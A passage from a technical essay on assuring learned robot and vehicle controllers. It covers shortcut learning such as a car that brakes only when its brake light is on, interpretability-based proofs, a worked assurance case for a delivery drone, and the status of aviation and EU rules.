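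*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a similar "inertia problem" in cars trained by imitation, which earlier researchers traced to misleading correlations. A car that has stopped tends to stay stopped, because in the recordings a stationary car is usually still stationary in the next frame. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports causal confusion in reward functions learned from human preferences on three robot tasks, even with many comparisons.

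### Which checks would have caught it

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres from a pedestrian, with its brake light off. It could stop in 10 metres, but a network that brakes only when the light is on never starts braking, so the car reaches the pedestrian in two seconds.

| Check | Catches the fault? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Error on unseen recordings | No | The light and the braking still go together |
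| Proof that slight pixel changes don't alter the action | Probably not | Switching the light changes its pixels by more than such proofs usually allow |
| Proof that the network brakes for any nearby pedestrian | Yes | The set of pictures must include the light both on and off |
| Closed-loop proof, simulation or test drive | Yes | The run must start with the light off, and the light must respond to the brakes |
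| Switching the light and watching the action | Yes | Someone must suspect the light |
| Reading the rule | Yes | The controller must be readable |

An ordinary requirement to stop for pedestrians would therefore have exposed the fault even if no one had suspected the light, so the argument from incomplete specifications is weaker in this case than it looks. The fault went unnoticed because the developer checked only the prediction error. One closed-loop run would have revealed it.

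A proof can still miss the fault if its model of the camera is wrong. Suppose an engineer trains an image generator on the recordings, as was done with simulator pictures for TaxiNet, with only distance and speed as inputs. Drivers near a pedestrian in the recordings were nearly always braking, so the generator draws nearby pedestrians with the dashboard brake light on. The network brakes in every such picture, and even a closed-loop proof succeeds. In the real car, the light is off as it approaches a pedestrian, so the network doesn't brake and the car hits them. A person who could read the network's rule would notice the problem, and so would a tester who covered the dashboard.

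Once someone suspects a shortcut, its absence can become part of the specification. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) writes the condition as

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u),

where a is the action, u stands for the features that should determine it, and v for the shortcut features. For a controller without randomness, this means that π(u, v) = π(u, v′) for every pair of values v and v′. A verifier can check it by joining two copies of the network that share u but receive different values of v. For the car, u describes the road and v is the light. The engineer has to know what v is, and has to be able to vary it separately in the pictures.

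Statistics from the recordings may not identify v. In one of de Haan and colleagues' control tasks, two of the three inputs caused the expert's action and the third was misleading. Once the previous state and action were known, each input added at most 0.03 bits of information about the next action, and the misleading input added the most.

They therefore trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs switched off, ran it with different subsets, and recorded the reward. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, so the method estimates a separate score for each input instead of trying every subset. On the two control tasks, it found the true causes after tens of runs. Nobody had to examine the inside of the network, but the inputs had to represent separate things. When the researchers mixed the inputs of one task together, the results got worse.

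### Finding the cause in a large policy

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of vision-language-action policies. During training, each of two tasks had its own camera angle, so a policy could tell from the angle which task to do and ignore the instruction. When the researchers swapped the angles, some policies did the task paired with the angle in training, but SmolVLA never did. Replacing SmolVLA's pretrained vision-language network with a different one generally made the results worse, even with the same robot data.

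They also looked for the shortcut in the policies' internal values. For each familiar pair of task and angle, they averaged the values from which the policy computes its actions. They then measured how far the values for a swapped pair lay from each average:

margin = (distance to the instructed task's average − distance to the camera angle's average) / distance between the averages.

If the distances are 3 and 1 and the averages are 4 apart, the margin is 0.5. A positive margin means the values are closer to those for the task the angle suggests. Over 21 combinations of policy and camera difference, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the policy took the shortcut. An engineer can therefore screen policies without running a robot. But the engineer must already know the misleading cue to compute the margin, and could then use a swapped-angle test to see directly whether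 the policy takes the shortcut.

Looking inside the policies was more useful for repair. Gerigk and colleagues blocked parts of the input at one layer at a time and found that the pictures pushed the action towards the shortcut in early layers, and that in some policies the instruction corrected this in later layers. They then changed the training so that the internal values computed from the pictures predicted the task less reliably, which often eliminated the shortcut.

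A wrong explanation of a failure can lead researchers to fix the wrong thing. Agia describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls tended to appear with a white background. The robot learned this association, often knocked the upper book down, and succeeded in only 44% of runs. One diagnostic, which compared failed and successful runs, identified the stacked book as the cause. Another, Cupid, traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations accordingly, the robot succeeded in 84% of runs. Both explanations were plausible, and only the result of the repair gave a reason to prefer Cupid's.

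### How understanding can shorten a proof

Understanding a network can also make its properties easier to prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, or almost 17 million, so running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

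The researchers worked out how the networks do the task by studying their weights. The attention operation gives each number an attention weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 when the number rises by 1, and the network outputs the number with the most attention weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can use these facts to check far fewer cases. For example, if a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs related to them.

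| What the proof uses | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of the mechanism | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The fuller account of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with related terms bounded separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks' real accuracy is 99.9% throughout. The shorter proofs guarantee less because they assume the worst case for every part of the network they don't explain. The proof in the last row loses more because, like interval propagation, it ignores the input that the terms share. These losses multiply, so simplifying several matrices in a row gave a bound on the combined error that was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

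Gross and colleagues had to write these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to derive them automatically from the features found by a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gave useful bounds for individual layers of one type, but not for the whole model.

These methods are still far from handling robot controllers, though size is not always the reason. The navigation robot's network has about 4,600 parameters, fewer than these transformers, but its inputs vary continuously, its actions change what it senses next, and its specification must hold from every start rather than on average. If a controller made the right decision 95% of the time, independently at each step, only about 21% of runs with thirty decisions would be free of mistakes. Size is a problem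 for typical vision-language-action policies, which are roughly 90 to 210 times larger than the story-writing model, and nobody has a useful bound even for that model.

A more immediate use of compact proofs, described in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), is to assess any explanation of a network's mechanism. A more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound, and a simpler one should give a shorter proof.

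### Objections to requiring interpretability

A proof is valid, and can be useful, whether or not anyone understands the network. For example, two tools proved that the navigation robot reaches its goal, even though nobody can read its controller. But a proof doesn't settle doubts about the model it relies on, as the generator that draws the brake light shows.

Explanations can also look right and be wrong. A saliency map colours the pixels that seem to have influenced a network's output. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of map by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The maps should have changed completely, because the network had lost what it learned. Some did, but maps made by guided backpropagation hardly changed. For the brake-light car, such a map might outline a pedestrian who has no effect on the network's output.

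*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applied a stricter test to circuits, which are small parts of a network that supposedly produce its behaviour. The researchers joined each circuit to the full network, gave both the same input, and used α,β-CROWN to check whether their outputs stayed close for every small change to a picture. For a network trained on TaxiNet's runway pictures, only 9.5% of the circuits found by the usual sampling method passed. On three other image collections, between 19% and 47% passed. When the verifier guided the search from the start, every circuit passed. The TaxiNet circuits grew only from an average of 5.8 filters to 6.8, but finding each one took three minutes instead of a hundredth of a second. These results suggest that interpretability may need proof at least as much as the reverse.

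Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. She reasons that an explanation which always agreed with the model would be the model itself, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. She also disputes the claim that readable models perform worse, at least when their inputs are meaningful quantities. She seems right about simple control tasks such as balancing a pole, but not yet about tasks that depend on camera images.

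Even an accurate explanation can mislead people who rely on it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Their participants judged reviews and answered exam questions, so the size of the effect on robot operators is unknown. A manufacturer could measure it by planting faults and comparing how many of them operators catch with and without the explanation.

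Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that drugs are accepted on the basis of trials. Testing might likewise be enough for robots when failures are common enough to count. It is not enough for rare accidents, which would take millions of hours of testing to measure, or for controllers that change with every software update. Proofs and independent safeguards can partly compensate for these limits without making the controller readable, so the limits are not by themselves an argument for interpretability.

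### What each purpose requires

| Purpose | Interpretability is | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Useful | Closed-loop proofs and tests, and experiments that change one suspected cause |
| Extending a claim to new conditions | Necessary if nobody can prove or test anything there | Otherwise, a new proof or new trials |
| Supervising a running robot | Replaceable | A calibrated alarm, a safety filter and a verified fallback |
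| Investigating an accident | Useful | Complete records, the exact software, and replay with altered inputs |

Errors are hard to find when they depend on a cue nobody has thought of, and a readable rule is the quickest way to discover such a cue. Verification can also help if it finds all the failures instead of returning a single example. Marzari proposes methods that measure how much of the input space is unsafe and list the unsafe regions. Exact answers require too much computation for most networks, so the practical versions give probabilistic guarantees. These methods show where the controller fails but not why.

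Understanding a controller matters most when extending a claim about it to new conditions, and large policies are the hardest to understand. A reader can predict what the clipped controller will do under a heavier load, but nobody can predict what a vision-language-action policy will do in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the manufacturer should limit its claim to conditions that it has tested. Reading a controller isn't always enough to predict its behavior, as the pendulum formula's hidden cycles showed.

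An operator with a second or two to react has no time to study an explanation, so supervision depends on the alarm and the fallback.

In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Investigators could establish this from the recorded data and the design of the surrounding software, without explaining why the system chose each label.

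A policy that turns pictures directly into actions leaves no such labels in its records. Investigators would have to replay the pictures through the same network, with the same random numbers, and change one thing at a time until the action changed. They would find the cause of the brake-light car's action as soon as they switched the light on.

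## Assembling the evidence for approval

An authority has to judge a controller before it enters service. No single proof, trial or inspection is enough for this, so the manufacturer has to combine them into one argument and show the limits of each.

### Certificates and certification

A mathematical certificate, such as a Lyapunov or barrier function, proves a property of the equations of a closed loop. Certification is an authority's decision that a product meets the legal requirements for its use. To certify a drone, the authority has to consider whether the battery can catch fire, whether the factory builds every drone like the prototype, and whether the mechanics know when to ground it, none of which a Lyapunov function covers.

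A proof can still count as evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace tested this in a joint project, and EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal methods can help meet some of the agency's key objectives for machine learning. The test case was a network that helps maintenance staff on the ground by estimating how long bearings will last, which is a very different task from controlling an aircraft.

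### From a top claim to evidence

An assurance case starts with a top claim precise enough that evidence could show it to be false. Its author splits the claim into narrower ones that together imply it, and keeps splitting until one kind of evidence can support each one. The author also writes down the assumptions behind each piece of evidence so that reviewers can challenge them more easily.

Assembling evidence can turn into a search for reasons to approve. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died, although the aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, and had misjudged the fire hazard. A useful safety case therefore also records what would defeat each claim, and reviewers should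 look for it.

### A case for a delivery drone

A hypothetical 6-kilogram drone carries parcels of up to 2 kilograms in daylight. Ten times a second, a small neural network computes a target acceleration from the drone's position, speed and tilt, and conventional software converts it into rotor speeds. A separate network finds the landing pad in camera images. If the drone strays more than 3 metres from its path, a simple fallback controller stops and lands it.

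The top claim is that the drone, within its operational design domain, seriously injures someone on the ground less than once in a million flight hours.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller never requests more than 4 m/s² sideways | Network bound over all permitted inputs | The drone runs the network that the verifier checked | Rounding on the flight computer; a sensor value outside the permitted range |
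| The drone stays within 3 m of its path and drifts sideways at 2 m/s at most | Reachability result for each five-second leg, ending inside the next leg's starting set | Total mass of 6 to 8 kg; gusts add at most 1 m/s² | An overweight parcel; a worn rotor; stronger gusts beside a tall building |
| Above the pad, the drone settles near its hover point and stays there | Lyapunov certificate that allows for gusts | The last leg ends inside the region of attraction | A swinging parcel that the model leaves out |
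| The camera network places the pad to within 0.5 m in 99% of approaches | Shift trials in rain, low sun and snow | The trials represent the conditions of use | A condition nobody tried, such as a wet pad that reflects the sky |
| The fallback takes over within 0.4 s of the drone leaving its corridor | Monitor tests with deliberate faults | The measured position is wrong by at most 1.5 m | A satellite receiver that fails without warning |
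| The fallback stops the drone from 4 m/s within 2 m, then lands it | Barrier certificate and flight tests | It can brake at 4 m/s² against any permitted gust | A low battery; a broken rotor |
| The switching rule covers every case, and the drone carries the tested software | Inspection of the rule and the build records | The reviewers are competent and independent | A late change that nobody recorded |

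The distance the drone must keep from buildings depends on several of these claims. Suppose the controller starts steering towards a wall when the drone is already at the edge of its corridor and drifting outwards at 2 metres per second. The controller and a gust together can accelerate the drone at 5 metres per second squared. In the 0.4 seconds before the fallback takes over, the drone moves 1.2 metres and reaches 4 metres per second. It then needs 2 metres to stop. Adding the 3-metre corridor and the 1.5-metre position error gives 7.7 metres, so a route 9 metres from the nearest wall leaves a margin of 1.3 metres.

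(A limiter after the network would enforce the 4 m/s² bound in one line of code. A reviewer should ask why the case relies on a proof instead.)

Test flights are needed to measure how often the drone will need its fallback, because the calculation doesn't show this. According to the reachability proof, the drone never leaves its corridor, so every departure on a real flight means that an assumption has failed. Suppose the drone flies for 3,000 hours without a departure, and the fallback lands it safely in all 300 trials that trigger it. With 95% confidence in each figure, departures occur less than once in 1,000 hours and the fallback fails less than 1% of the time. If at most one crash in 50 would hit somebody, the injury rate is below 0.2 per million hours, well within the limit in the top claim.

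That multiplication assumes the fallback is as reliable after a real departure as it was in the trials. If one departure in ten comes from a fault that also disables the fallback, such as the failure of a satellite receiver that both controllers use, the bound rises to about 2.2 per million hours and the case fails. A second receiver would probably improve this drone's safety more than another proof about its network.

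### What the rules ask for

An authority will compare the case with its rules and guidance. In October 2026, most of these were still guidance, drafts or voluntary standards. The table includes the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and a joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE, two industry bodies.

| Document | Verification and robustness | Explainability | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Tests on independent data; numerical bounds on generalisation; stability under small input changes | For engineers and for users | No |
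| EASA's proposed rules | Checks of performance and robustness, then monitoring in service | Users must understand the system's limits | Not yet |
| FAA roadmap | Evidence that the FAA and the applicant agree on for each project | People must be able to understand or oversee decisions | No |
| ED-324/ARP6983, from EUROCAE and SAE | Checks of the data, the trained model and the installed model | Among the problems that prompted the standard | No, still a draft |
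| UL 4600, for autonomous vehicles | A safety case with evidence for every claim | No requirement for a readable network | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles | A safety argument for the AI components, including their robustness | One of several properties to consider | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Outside assessment of certain safety functions that use machine learning | Records of safety-related decisions, kept for a year | From 20 January 2027 |
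| EU AI Act, high-risk rules for products | Appropriate accuracy and robustness | Output that users can interpret | From 2 August 2028, with exceptions |

### Aviation

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why existing aviation standards don't fit neural networks. Software testers normally have to show that their tests exercised all the code. But in a neural network, every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test case can achieve 100% coverage while showing almost nothing about the network. All three work for aircraft and equipment makers, which have an interest in new rules, but the regulators share this concern. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline*, assurance of such systems can't rely on traditional design methods.

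Aviation engineers grade components by how serious the effects of a failure could be, from A (catastrophic) down to D (minor) and E (none). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B, and at lower levels only those trained offline by supervised learning. This rules out a learned flight controller for an airliner, which would normally be level A.

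The restriction to supervised learning also excludes many of the controllers that researchers have verified, because they were trained with reinforcement learning. A controller trained by imitation fits the guidance better, even though its errors can grow when it runs in closed loop. In June 2026, EASA proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August.

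In Issue 02, EASA describes its objectives as a first set rather than definitive guidance, and warns that following them doesn't guarantee approval. The agency can still refer to them in a certification project. Their practical value varies, because robustness to small input changes is easier to prove than a useful bound on generalisation. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu describe a way to enlarge the small regions that robustness proofs cover. The method groups similar data points and verifies a radius around each group's centre. A monitor could then raise an alarm whenever an input falls outside every verified region.

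Formal rules are further off. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal it presents as aviation's response to the AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that safety-related systems may not keep learning in operation, and reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers black-box systems unsuitable for such uses. EASA is less strict in its guidance, where it expects additional safety measures if nobody can fully explain a network.

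The FAA works from individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap favours networks that stay fixed after training and recommends starting with advisory functions at level D. Collins chose such a function for its trial, a compact network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance and recorded this in an "issue paper". This agreement is not yet an approval of the product. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom (Cofer) works for Collins, call the project a valuable pathfinder.

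The regulators also disagree about what to examine. The FAA is concerned that ED-324/ARP6983 emphasises how a developer builds a network more than how the finished network behaves. It wants figures for the deployed model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to input changes and how completely the data cover its input range. Verification results seem well suited to this approach, because a proof about a network holds regardless of how the network was trained.

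EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, after an earlier target of mid-2026. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D. A separate analysis of what reinforcement learning requires is due in June 2027.

### Road vehicles, machinery and the AI Act

UL 4600 is the closest of these documents to the drone case above. It requires developers to write a safety case and have it independently assessed, but leaves the methods and pass marks largely up to them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI components inside a vehicle and supplements older standards on faults and on hazards that arise without a fault. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

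The Machinery Regulation will matter most to makers of industrial robots. It requires assessment by an outside body when a safety function uses machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". This wording clearly covers a system that keeps learning but is less clear about a network frozen before sale. The requirement also depends on which component performs the safety function. If a learned controller moves a robot arm and a conventional laser scanner stops it when someone comes near, the scanner provides the safety function. The regulation therefore gives manufacturers another reason to keep the safeguard separate from the learned controller.

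An amending law of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI safety components in products, and 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure. For civil aviation and motor vehicles, the Act works mainly through sector laws, so EASA is writing its own rules. The Act's aviation entry concerns unmanned aircraft, so the delivery drone would come under it. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied directly to machinery, but the July law was partly meant to reduce overlaps with product rules, so a robot maker should check the amended text.

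### What authorities have approved

No aviation authority appears to have approved a learned component for safety-critical flight control. The systems closest to approval advise or assist a pilot. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, described a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that detects other aircraft and was expected to be approved by early 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues later expected EASA's first approvals by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions a traffic-detection system that might be certified early in 2026. No announcement of an approval seems to have followed. When EASA (2026) described its work to Asia-Pacific authorities in September, it listed guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved product.

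An aircraft system described as "autonomous" may not use a learned flight controller. Merlin, a US company, is developing a system to fly an aircraft from take-off to touchdown. Ryan (2026), in *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*, reports that New Zealand's aviation authority, working with the FAA, completed a review of how Merlin had tested two components. The review was a software milestone and did not certify the system. One component is the flight-control computer, which directs the aircraft's path, and nothing in Ryan's account suggests that it is learned. The other interprets spoken instructions from air traffic control and uses machine learning to process language. Merlin and the authority have agreed on what evidence the language processing will need.

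The speech component could still affect safety, because it can turn an instruction about heading, altitude or speed into a command for the flight-control computer. If it transcribes "three one zero" as "two one zero", even a fully verified controller will fly the wrong heading. Merlin's assurance case therefore needs a claim about mistranscribed instructions, perhaps with evidence that air traffic controllers notice an incorrect reply in time.

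The US Air Force has flown learned controllers in experimental flights of the X-62A, a modified F-16, including in mock combat against another fighter. Safety pilots were on board, ready to take over. Permission for these test flights did not amount to approval for service.

Authorities have approved whole driving systems that contain learned components. In December 2021 Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot for motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres per hour, with a driver who must take over when asked. It later raised the limit to 95. California's regulators allow Waymo to carry paying passengers without a driver. These decisions show that authorities will accept neural networks in vehicles under stated limits, but not that any particular network is safe in another vehicle.

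### What reopens the case

Approval applies to a particular design in particular conditions. If the drone's maker retrains its flight controller, the network bound, the reachability result and the hover certificate all need new proofs. The fallback's proof still holds because it doesn't involve the network. But the 3,000 test hours were flown with the old controller, and ten drones flying ten hours a day would need a month to repeat them, so a company that retrained every month would be testing almost constantly.

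EASA's approach is to keep learning offline and require a controlled, documented process for each update. Under the AI Act, a significant design change can make an older system subject to the high-risk rules. The Machinery Regulation treats some later changes as "substantial modifications", and whoever makes one takes on the manufacturer's duties for the parts it affects.

New hardware can invalidate a case even if the network stays the same. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under EASA's guidance, any change to the computer that runs a network requires an analysis of which objectives to reassess. Suppose a new flight computer takes 0.6 seconds instead of 0.4 to hand over to the drone's fallback. The drone then moves 2.1 metres and reaches 5 metres per second before the fallback takes over, and it needs another 3.1 metres to stop. With the corridor and the position error included, it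 could travel 9.7 metres towards a wall 9 metres away.

Expanding the operational design domain affects different claims depending on what is added. Carrying 3-kilogram parcels takes the drone outside the range of masses covered by its reachability proof. Night deliveries don't affect that proof but require new trials of the camera network.

An incident can also show that a claim was wrong all along. UL 4600 calls for developers to choose measurements that would reveal this in service. For the drone, the obvious measurement is how often it leaves its corridor. If the true rate were at most one departure per 1,000 hours, the chance of five in the first 1,000 hours would be less than 1 in 250. But the reachability proof rules out any departure, so after even one, the company has to find out which assumption failed, and ground the fleet if the same failure could disable the fallback.
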